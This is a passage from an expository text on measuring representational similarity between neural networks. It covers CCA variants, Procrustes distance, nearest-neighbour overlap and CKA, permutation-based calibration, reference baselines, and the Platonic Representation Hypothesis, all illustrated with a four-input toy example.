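Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another two sums that correlate as strongly as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller model has no dimensions left. The usual score is the average of these correlations:

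CCA score = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p,

where p is the number of units in the smaller model.

In the example, we can find the correlations by eye. A's vertical coordinates are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and B's horizontal ones are 0, 0, 0 and 6. Both separate the truck from the animals, and they correlate perfectly, so ρ₁ = 1. The second correlation compares the animals' positions along the line they lie on in each model. The robin, penguin and trout are at 0, 1 and 3 in A and at 0, 3 and 4 in B, which gives ρ₂ = 0.89. The average of the two correlations is 0.95.

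With four inputs and two units in each model, at least one canonical correlation is always 1. After centring, each unit's four values have only three degrees of freedom, so each model's two units span a plane in a three-dimensional space, and two planes through the origin of that space always share a line. A score of 0.95 for two models that disagree about penguins is therefore less impressive than it looks.

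CCA also treats every direction as equally important, including directions that contain little but noise. Two variants try to correct this:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the directions with the most variation, usually enough to account for 99 per cent of it, and then applies CCA. A and B both need two directions to reach 99 per cent, so the score stays at 0.95.
- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations that account for more of one model's activations. That raises the score to 0.97, because the perfect correlation for the truck now counts for more than the weaker one for the animals.

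A related approach predicts B's activations from A's by linear regression and reports the share of variation explained. Here, A explains 96 per cent of the variation in B, and B explains 95 per cent of the variation in A. The two figures can differ much more if one model contains everything in the other and much else. Williams warns against treating such predictions as similarity scores, because they show only whether one system has the information needed to reconstruct the other, which can be true even if the two organise that information differently.

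### Procrustes distance

To compute the Procrustes distance, we lay one model's points over the other's as closely as possible, using only rotation and reflection, and measure the remaining gap:

P = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

Researchers usually centre both tables, then often divide each by its overall size, ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, so that a difference in size alone doesn't count as a difference between the spaces. P then ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to √2 (about 1.41).

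After both steps, P² = 2 − 2s, which gives P without a search for the best rotation. In this formula, s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, divided by ‖X‖ × ‖Y‖. Singular values measure how far a table of numbers stretches space in each direction. For a table with two rows and two columns, their sum is √(sum of squared entries + 2 × |determinant|). Here that is √(436.8 + 2 × 102) = 25.3, so s = 25.3 / (4.33 × 6.30) = 0.93 and P = 0.38.

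An advantage of Procrustes distance is that we can see where the fit fails by looking at the gap for each item, which the overall figure of 0.38 doesn't show. On A's scale, the truck ends up 0.5 from its counterpart, the robin 0.9, and the penguin and the trout slightly more than 0.9 each. B's penguin lands at about (1.9, −0.3), roughly halfway between A's penguin and A's trout.

It is also a distance in the strict mathematical sense, so if models A and B are both very close to model C, they can't be far from each other. That makes it suitable for drawing a map of many models or sorting them into groups.

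### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

For this measure, we list each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many the lists have in common. With n inputs,

overlap = (1/n) × the sum over all inputs of (number of neighbours in common / k).

"Mutual" means that the neighbours are common to both models. With k = 1, the lists are short.

| Input | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | In common? |
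|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | penguin | penguin | yes |
| Penguin | robin | trout | no |
| Trout | penguin | penguin | yes |
| Truck | trout | robin | no |

The overlap is 2/4 = 0.50. Chance gives k/(n − 1) = 1/3, as would a permutation baseline on average. This score indicates less agreement between the two models than any score so far, and the table shows the penguin's change of neighbour directly. But the truck's change of neighbour lowers the score just as much. The overlap would also be 0.50 if the models agreed about the penguin and disagreed about two other inputs, so it helps to report the overlap for each input as well as the average.

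The choice of k makes a large difference in small collections. With k = 2, the overlap is 0.88 and the overlap expected by chance is 0.67. With k = 3, every other input is a neighbour, so the overlap is always 1. Some studies divide the number of shared inputs by the number that appear on either list, instead of by k, and call the result Jaccard similarity. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the overlap is 0.50 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

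Nearest neighbours can also serve as a filter for CKA. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a version called CKNNA, which keeps only the inner products between inputs that are among each other's k nearest in both models. With k = 2, only the three pairs of animals remain. If we also exclude each input's product with itself, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.18, because much of the agreement CKA measured in this example came from the truck.

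### The same measures on a stretched copy

The table shows which changes leave each score the same. Distances are straight-line, and the Procrustes distance includes centring and division by size.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Enlarging the whole space | Any invertible linear map | Any change that keeps the k nearest neighbours | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranks | ignored | ignored | not ignored | not ignored | Do both models order pairs of inputs from similar to dissimilar in the same way? |
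| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | not ignored | not ignored | Do the models' largest distinctions match? |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | not ignored | Can we recover the same information by linear combination, however faint it is? |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | ignored | not ignored | not ignored | How closely do the two arrangements fit, and which inputs don't fit? |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | ignored | ignored | not ignored | ignored | Do both models place the same inputs next to each other? |

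An invertible linear map is one that we can undo, such as stretching one axis. Such a map leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if SVCCA keeps the same directions when it discards the rest. The PWCCA score can change even under a rotation.

These properties can reverse a conclusion. Suppose we copy A and multiply the copy's horizontal coordinates by ten. As in the earlier example of the penguin, puffin and seal, the next layer could cancel this change, so the outputs need not differ. We can now compare A with both B and the stretched copy.

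| Measure | A and B | A and its stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranks | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Linear CKA | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| CCA, average correlation | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

By RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, A is more similar to B than to a stretched copy of itself. CCA and nearest-neighbour overlap give the opposite result. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things, so someone has to decide whether stretching an axis counts as a real change.

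### When are two representations the same?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this decision is part of any claim about representations. Before we say that two models have "the same representation", we have to state which transformations turn a representation into another description of the same thing. In mathematics, a set of transformations that we can combine and undo is called a group. Yao and colleagues compare three, each of which contains the one before:

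- Isometries are rotations, reflections and shifts. They preserve distances.
- Similarities also allow us to enlarge or shrink the whole space. They preserve angles, the order of distances and linear CKA, but not the distances themselves.
- Affine maps allow any invertible linear map and any shift. They preserve straight lines, the number of dimensions and CCA scores, but not angles or nearest neighbours.

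Model A and a copy of twice the size are therefore the same under similarities but different under isometries. A and its stretched copy are the same only under affine maps. A and B are different even under affine maps, which preserve proportions along a line, because the penguin lies a third of the way from the robin to the trout in A but three quarters of the way in B.

Whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps depends on what we want to find out. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, gave a good argument for ignoring them, which is that the following layer can always undo such a map, so it makes no difference to what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues object that it does affect how a network learns, because training picks up directions with large variation first. They also found that networks trained from different random weights had similar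 directions of large variation, which a measure that allows any linear map would ignore. We can ignore the stretching these maps cause if we only want to know whether two models contain the same information, but not if we want to know whether they arrange concepts in the same way, because stretching changes which concepts are close together.

Allowing any linear map also has a practical drawback, which the four inputs illustrate. If each model gains a third unit that is 0.01 for the penguin and 0 for the other three inputs, the points hardly move and CKA stays at 0.85. But the four points no longer lie in a plane, and an affine map can carry any four such points to any other four. All the canonical correlations therefore become 1, and CCA no longer detects any difference between A and B.

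Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps can't tell two models' activation tables apart if each layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Under these conditions, some invertible linear map turns one table into the other exactly, so the measure must give both the same score against any third table. Yao and colleagues conclude that, with few inputs and wide layers, the claim that models are converging on one representation is nearly trivial if it allows any linear map. If it allows only isometries, which preserve distances, the claim is probably false, since there is no reason to expect the same absolute distances in models with different widths and training objectives.

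The right group also depends on where in the network we record. In the attention step of a language model, the model computes how much one token draws on another from the inner product of two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If we double every key and halve every query, the inner products and the model's outputs stay the same. They also stay the same if we apply any invertible linear map to the queries and the map that cancels it to the keys. Two copies of one model could therefore have quite different angles between their keys. Applying CKA to the keys could make the copies look like different models, even though the activations that pass from layer to layer are identical.

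Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model's weights are facts about that model, but argue that these facts belong to one training run. A broader claim requires showing that the angles stay much the same when the model is trained again.

A measure that ignores rotation is sometimes unsuitable because the individual axes have meanings. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating the space would mix brightness with other properties, but the measure would still treat the original and rotated versions as identical.

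### What a score implies about readable information

A geometric score is more useful if it reflects what a later layer could get out of the representation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that several of the standard scores do. We first choose a target, which is a number for each input, such as 3 for the truck and −1 for each animal. We then find the best linear readout in each model, which is the weighted sum of its units that best follows the target, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Finally, we compare the two readouts' outputs over all the inputs.

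Harvey and colleagues proved that linear CKA is the average agreement between these outputs over random targets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

CKA = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √(E⟨Xw, Xw⟩ × E⟨Yv, Yv⟩).

Here Xw and Yv are the outputs of the two readouts, ⟨ , ⟩ is their inner product, and E is the average over targets that are uncorrelated from one input to the next. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights gives the version of CCA that averages the squared correlations.

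Two models can disagree on one target even when their average agreement over targets is high. For the truck target, the outputs of the two readouts correlate at 0.92. For a target that separates the penguin from the other animals (2 for the penguin, −1 for the robin and the trout, and 0 for the truck), they correlate at −0.30, although CKA is 0.85. Harvey and colleagues show how to calculate the best and worst agreement over all targets, and suggest that a fixed target may suit a comparison with a particular hypothesis. For a study of one concept, a fixed target seems much better than the average.

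Procrustes distance is a stricter measure than the average difference between readouts. If the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be similar. But similar readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two models' tables of inner products is concentrated in a few dimensions. A low Procrustes distance is good evidence that the same information is available to a linear readout, but a high one doesn't rule this out.

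These results concern what a linear readout could extract, but the rest of the network may use something else. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks of different designs performed a task in much the same way, although the geometry of their representations differed.

A later paper leaves geometry out altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations, Z₁ and Z₂, as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input X:

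I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

Under this definition, two representations are perfectly similar if, once we know either one, the other adds no information about the input. This is far too generous for our purpose. A and B each give the four inputs four different points, so either representation identifies the input completely, and the definition counts them as perfectly similar. Kornblith and colleagues had already rejected mutual information as a similarity measure for a related reason, which is that it ignores any change that can be undone, however much that change distorts the space. The 2026 paper treats the definition as an ideal case and develops graded scores for practical use.

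### Testing the measures themselves

There is no pair of neural networks whose similarity everybody agrees on, so researchers can't test a similarity measure the way they would test a thermometer in boiling water. They have to construct cases in which they can defend an answer about how similar the networks are.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks that had the same ten-layer design but started from different random weights. Each layer in one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent and the average canonical correlation only 1.4 per cent. This result greatly improved CKA's reputation, but it came from small image-recognition networks. On transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and a version of canonical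 correlation analysis did slightly better than linear CKA.

In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt proposed instead to judge a measure by whether its scores follow differences in how well classifiers perform when trained on the representations. They compared three measures, and Procrustes distance did well overall. In 2022, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues examined the reliability of CKA, and Harvey and colleagues cite their paper among studies of the limits of geometric measures.

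*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It uses two methods to establish the right answer.

One of the benchmark's approaches, grounding by prediction, is to train models that differ only in their random starting point and check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual answers. This is easy to apply, but similar answers don't guarantee similar representations, as shown by the networks with identical outputs but different internal representations.

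In grounding by design, they build groups of models that ought to differ, and check whether a measure rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. There are four tests of this kind:

- In the label test, some models learn from correct labels and others from labels that are partly or completely random.
- In the shortcut test, the training inputs contain an artificial clue that gives away the label always, sometimes or never.
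- In the augmentation test, the models train on data with different amounts of added variation.
- In the layer test, which uses a single model, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

The shortcut test comes closest to checking whether a model recognises penguins or ice. The table gives some published results for this test and the label test on one image model (ResNet18) and one language model (BERT). A score of 1 means the measure rated every pair from the same group as more similar than every pair from different groups.

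| Measure | Shortcut, images | Shortcut, text | Labels, images | Labels, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| SVCCA | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Procrustes, divided by size | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Procrustes, original size | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

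Most of these measures perfectly separated the image models in the shortcut test. The inputs probably explain why this result differs from the high RSA scores of Dujmović and colleagues' pixel networks. The ReSi test images carried random clues, so models that relied on the clue arranged the images differently from those that relied on the object. In the pixel experiment, the clue still matched the category. The choice of inputs can therefore matter more than the choice of measure.

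For text, no measure in the benchmark did well on the shortcut test. Three measures based on nearest neighbours tied for the best score on BERT, 0.64. A high similarity score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they rely on the same features of a text.

No measure performed best in every domain. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images, although researchers seldom use it there. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out. Klabunde and colleagues cautiously recommend CKA or a related measure called distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for image models and measures based on nearest neighbours for graphs.

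Data preparation also mattered. The two versions of Procrustes distance in the table differ only in whether the researcher divides the activations by their overall size. On the label test for text, the version that divides scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86. The size of the activations evidently contained information about how BERT had been trained, which dividing removed.

The benchmark paper acknowledges several limits. Even careful training can't fully control what a model learns, so two models in the same group may differ internally, and a measure that correctly detects the difference would score lower. Apart from the layer test, the results cover only the last hidden layer. The largest language model had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

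Williams recommends reporting several measures because no single score captures everything that matters. But there are dozens of measures, so a researcher could keep trying them until one produced the desired result. It is safer to choose the measures before computing any scores, based on which changes should count as real, and then report them all. In the penguin example, at least one measure should respond when the penguin's nearest neighbour changes from a robin to a trout.

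## Deciding how high a score must be to count as agreement

To interpret a linear CKA score, we need to know what other pairs of systems would score on the same inputs. If A and B score 0.60 on 200 pictures, that doesn't mean they agree about 60 per cent of anything, and two systems with nothing in common might score just as high.

The example with the robin, penguin, trout and truck shows how misleading a raw score can be. The two models had a CKA of 0.85. Suppose we shuffle the rows of B's table, so that we compare, for example, A's robin with B's truck. There are 24 ways to pair the four inputs. The average CKA over all 24 is 0.48, but three of the wrong pairings score higher than the right one. One of these, which swaps B's robin and trout, scores almost exactly 1.

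The scores from shuffled pairings form a permutation baseline, the range of scores expected by chance. The p-value is the share of all pairings, including the correct one, that score at least as high as the correct one. Here it is 4/24, or about 0.17. Four inputs are too few to give strong evidence of agreement, whatever the score, because they can be paired in only 24 ways and the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04.

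### Why unrelated representations score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two effects that inflate raw scores. One comes from the width of the layers. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, all varying independently with a variance of 1, and we record them on 101 inputs.

1. Take one unit from A and one from B. Their covariance, which is the average product of their centred activations, should be 0, but in a limited sample it is usually a little above or below. Its square averages 1/(n − 1) for n inputs, here 0.01.
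2. CKA adds up these squares, which can't cancel out. Over 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of units, they come to about 25.
3. Do the same within each system. Every unit's covariance with itself is about 1, which gives 50, and chance adds about 25 more. The total is 75.
4. Divide as in the CKA formula: 25 / (√75 × √75) = 0.33.

With d units in each system, the result is roughly d/(n + d), or simply d/n when there are far more inputs than units.

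Width also inflates the score when the systems have something in common. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of systems with a fixed amount of shared signal and proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. By the arithmetic above, a true score of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.85 with 4,000 units and 1,000 inputs.

In real networks, many units rise and fall together, so what matters is how many directions the activations really use. The participation ratio estimates this number. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, it is

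r = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten directions with equal variance give a participation ratio of r = 10. The average CKA score over all possible shuffles is exactly √(r_A × r_B) / (n − 1). In the four-input example, the ratios are 1.47 and 1.42, so the average is 1.44/3 = 0.48. If A and B both have a participation ratio of 85 on our 200 pictures, the average is 85/199 = 0.43, so chance alone can explain a large part of the 0.60.

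When two systems are unrelated, Procrustes scores rise with width, like CKA scores, and PWCCA comes close to its maximum once there are more units than inputs. RSA stays near zero at any width. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width either. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. An overlap of 0.20 would then be far above chance, while a CKA score of 0.20 could be below the chance level for CKA.

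### The best of many layer pairs

The other effect comes from searching for the best-matching layers. Suppose the shuffled scores for each pair of layers average 0.43, and 5 per cent exceed 0.45. The 16-layer and 24-layer models in the earlier example have 384 pairs of layers. If the pairs were independent, about 19 would exceed 0.45 by chance, and the best would score about 0.47.

The best score rises slowly as the number of layer pairs grows. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of 384 is about 3.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 6,400 is about 3.8. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent. Deeper models also tend to have wider layers, so having more pairs and having wider layers often raise the scores of the same models.

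Gröger and colleagues compared artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. The best raw CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two, although none of the layers were related.

### Calibrating the score

Their remedy works with any similarity measure that has a known maximum:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle B's rows, leave A's alone and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
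3. Put all 201 scores in order, including the correct one, and take the 191st from the bottom. This is the 95th-percentile threshold.
4. Rescale the correct score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1. Scores below the threshold also become 0.
5. For the p-value, count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the correct one, add 1 and divide by 201.

For measures with a maximum of 1, the rescaling in step 4 is

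calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

With an observed score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.27. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it subtracts a level that chance rarely exceeds instead of the average agreement expected by chance. In the four-input example, the threshold is 0.96, so the calibrated score is 0.

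If we report the score of the best pair of layers, we have to repeat the search under every shuffle. For each of the 200 shuffles, we shuffle all of B's layers in the same way, compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. We then set the threshold from these 200 maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best isn't enough, because in the test with artificial models that score still rose with the number of layers, while the score calibrated on the maxima stayed level. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure for several other measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) considers a possible complication, that the threshold may follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level.

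Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration on unrelated random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, using 200 shuffles. They drew the data from a normal distribution and from distributions with more extreme values. At the 5 per cent level, the procedure found agreement in no more than about 5 per cent of cases. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Calibrated CKA scores were close to those from the corrected version of CKA. The thresholds stabilised after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200, so they recommend at least 200.

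Calibration can change a study's conclusions. In comparisons of image and language models, it removed most of the apparent convergence when similarity was measured with CKA, but not when it was measured with neighbour overlap.

### What shuffling doesn't control

A calibrated score above zero shows that A and B respond to the same inputs in related ways, but the reason may be trivial, such as both responding to the white pixels in pictures of penguins on ice. Shuffling removes this kind of agreement from the baseline, so the agreement still counts towards the calibrated score. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated CKA scores of zero when they passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, but those inputs were random numbers, which lack the obvious groups that real photographs form.

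An untrained image network can pick up enough from pictures to match brain recordings better than a trained one does. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found this for V1, an early visual area, even though the untrained network labelled only 10 per cent of test images correctly and the trained one labelled 75 per cent. The study also computed scores that control for similarity between pixels, as the adjusted correlation for raw inputs does.

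Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is wrong if they come in groups. Suppose the 200 pictures are 20 frames from each of ten films, and the frames within a film look nearly identical. Almost any two systems will place the frames of one film together, so they will pass the test even if they disagree about which films are alike. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles when inputs are grouped. We can shuffle whole films, keeping their frames together, to test whether A and B arrange the films alike, or shuffle frames only within each film to test whether the systems also agree about the frames.

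Restricted shuffles are also useful for testing one concept. If a collection contains pictures of ten animals, we can shuffle each animal's pictures only among themselves. Every shuffle then keeps the easy differences between animals, such as penguins and camels, so a score above the threshold requires agreement about individual pictures of the same animal. Restricting the score to the penguin pictures would test agreement about penguins alone.

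### Untrained networks

We can estimate how much the inputs and the design contribute to a score by giving the same inputs to untrained copies of both models. Parra (2026) did this in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* and measured several other reference points on the same scale. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Copies trained on the same text differed mainly in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Parra then gave all the models the same 243 English sentences. The table shows the average linear CKA over the last eight layers.

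| Pair of models | CKA |
|---|---|
| English stories, different seeds | 0.90 |
| Machine code, different seeds | 0.86 |
| C, different seeds | 0.81 |
| Python, different seeds | 0.71 |
| Assembly, different seeds | 0.69 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 0.67 |
| C and assembly | 0.62 |
| English stories and code | about 0.51 |
| Python and C | 0.50 |
| Python and machine code | 0.23 |

On this scale, a score of 0.60 would be unimpressive, because two untrained networks scored 0.67. That figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only two networks, but it is well above the average of about 0.3 that shuffling would give at their participation ratios of between 62 and 83. The difference must come from what the two networks had in common without training, such as their design, their way of splitting text into tokens and the sentences themselves. Many inputs also contained the same text,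 because the models read each sentence after the earlier ones on its topic. Parra therefore treats the untrained networks as a matched reference, not as a chance level.

Trained models don't always score higher than untrained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, with those of untrained versions. For all three measures in the table, higher means more alike.

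| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |

Training appears to have destroyed the similarity measured by CKA and Procrustes, but to have created most of the similarity measured by neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low trained scores to a few units with very large activations, which dominated both CKA and Procrustes. Layer width probably contributed a lot to the high untrained scores, since the layers have hundreds of units and the comparison used only 24 pairs of words or concepts. This is a single pair of models, but *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also reports higher CKA for untrained language models than for trained ones. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), however, trained models scored 30 to 100 times higher than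 untrained ones on the two measures it used. An untrained reference therefore has to use the same measure and inputs as the main comparison.

### Copies from another seed

The score between B and a second copy of B, trained the same way from another seed, gives a practical ceiling for the score between A and B. If B and its copy score only 0.70, we can hardly expect A and B to score 0.90. Two different designs could in principle agree more closely than two copies of one design, so the ceiling is not a mathematical limit.

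Training several copies is better, because any one pair may be unusual. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained 30 copies under each condition and computed CKA for all 435 pairs. Few researchers can afford this for a large model, but some sets of copies are public. Klabunde and colleagues used 25 existing copies of BERT, trained with different seeds, for their benchmark. Outside researchers can't retrain the leading commercial models, so they may have to settle for a looser reference, such as two versions from the same developer.

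A high ceiling doesn't show that the copies have the concepts we are studying. Parra's machine-code models scored 0.86 with one another on English sentences, although their training text contained only 1 per cent of the distinct words in those sentences. Their activations had about three effective dimensions, so they could agree closely by responding to a few simple properties of the text. A score near the ceiling is therefore more convincing if the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions, is not very low.

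A score reported as a percentage of the ceiling can rise even when agreement falls, if the ceiling falls proportionally more. Reporting the score and the ceiling separately avoids this problem. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) trained models to make the representations of different people's brain activity more similar. As the weight on this goal increased, the average RSA score on new data fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and the estimated ceiling fell by 0.074. With no weight on similarity, the ceiling ranged from 0.252 to 0.456, depending on the seed. If it started at 0.35, the score would have risen from 44 to 49 per cent of the ceiling.

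### A pair known to differ

We should also check that the score is low for models we know to be different. We could build such models as Klabunde and colleagues did for the label test in their benchmark. They trained models on data in which 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the labels were random, with five models at each level. Comparing these models with ones trained on correct labels shows how far the score falls as the share of random labels grows.

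A more relevant pair for a study of penguins would differ in the feature we are worried about. We could train one copy of B to name the animal in each picture and another to name the setting. If these two copies score almost as high as A and B, the score on these inputs doesn't show whether A and B both respond to the animal. The inputs often cause this problem, for example when every penguin stands on ice.

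### What to report

Readers of a similarity score need to know the measure, how the researchers prepared the activations, which layers they used, and whether they chose those layers before seeing the scores. They also need to know the number of inputs, any groups among them, each layer's width and participation ratio, and the number and kind of shuffles. The table shows how to present the score, using invented figures that assume 200 pictures, linear CKA and layers chosen in advance. Each pair has its own threshold because the participation ratios differ.

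| Pair | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Untrained copies of A and B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B and a copy from another seed | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Copies of B trained on animals and on settings | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The results for A and B would be weak evidence that they share the concept of a penguin, even though the p-value could be as low as 1/201, or 0.005, with 200 shuffles. Their calibrated score of 0.27 is only slightly higher than the 0.22 for two networks trained to recognise different things. The next step would be to repeat the comparison with more pictures of penguins away from the ice.

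## Whether independently trained models come to represent things alike

If nearly all capable models arrange things in the same way, we would learn little about A and B from a high score, while a low one would need explaining. Researchers disagree about how alike models become. They have mostly argued about image models and language models, which are a hard test because they receive different kinds of input.

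### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and models trained on either are supposed to recover the same world behind them. The hypothesis is that capable models become more alike because they represent reality more accurately.

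Most of the evidence concerns the first claim. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more test tasks also had more similar representations. Their main experiment compared image models with language models:

1. Take captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The experiment used 1,024 of them.
2. Give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model.
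3. Find the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in the image model and of its caption in the language model.
4. Compute the average overlap between the two lists.

Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models. They also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics when they shared more neighbours. Image models that had learned from captions shared more neighbours with the language models than other image models did, as we would expect.

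The highest overlap was only about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance would give 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Why models might converge

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models might come to represent things alike. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A model that only has to tell penguins from camels can rely on the ice in the background, but one that also has to answer questions about flight and nests can't. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions, and larger networks may have a stronger tendency to do so, which would keep them from using their extra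 capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

These pressures could make models agree without making them agree about the world. To connect the two, Huh and colleagues described an idealised world made up of separate events, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. For a certain family of training methods, called contrastive learning, the best possible representation f satisfies

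⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and c is a constant. Suppose that penguins make up 5 per cent of observations and ice 10 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would form 0.5 per cent of the pairs. If they actually form 4 per cent, the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. Since each event has one picture and one caption, the pictures occur together exactly as often as the captions do. An image model and a language model would therefore end up with the same inner products, up to a constant.

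Huh and colleagues ran a small test with real data on colours. They estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the result with representations learned from text. Both roughly matched how people perceive the similarities between colours. This is evidence about particular concepts, but colours are an easy case because they vary along a few dimensions and both photographs and text contain a lot of information about them.

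The one-to-one assumption is false for most things. A caption can't convey everything about seeing a total eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect agreement to be limited to the information the two kinds of input share. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that the proposed endpoint isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This seems to be a problem with the wording more than with the argument, since models could still converge on one way of representing the same probabilities.

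### The trend after calibration

Wide layers and a search for the best-matching pair of layers both inflate raw similarity scores, so larger models could have looked more alike by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the picture-and-caption experiment with their calibration. They compared 12 language models with 17 image models, 204 pairs in all, and computed how closely each similarity measure followed the language models' ability.

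| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

These correlations measure how closely similarity tracks ability, not how similar the models are. The 0.85 means that better language models quite reliably share more neighbours with image models, but they still share few. The result therefore doesn't contradict Wu and Khosla's finding that language models are less alike in their near neighbours than overall.

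Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close pairs. It showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances to them.

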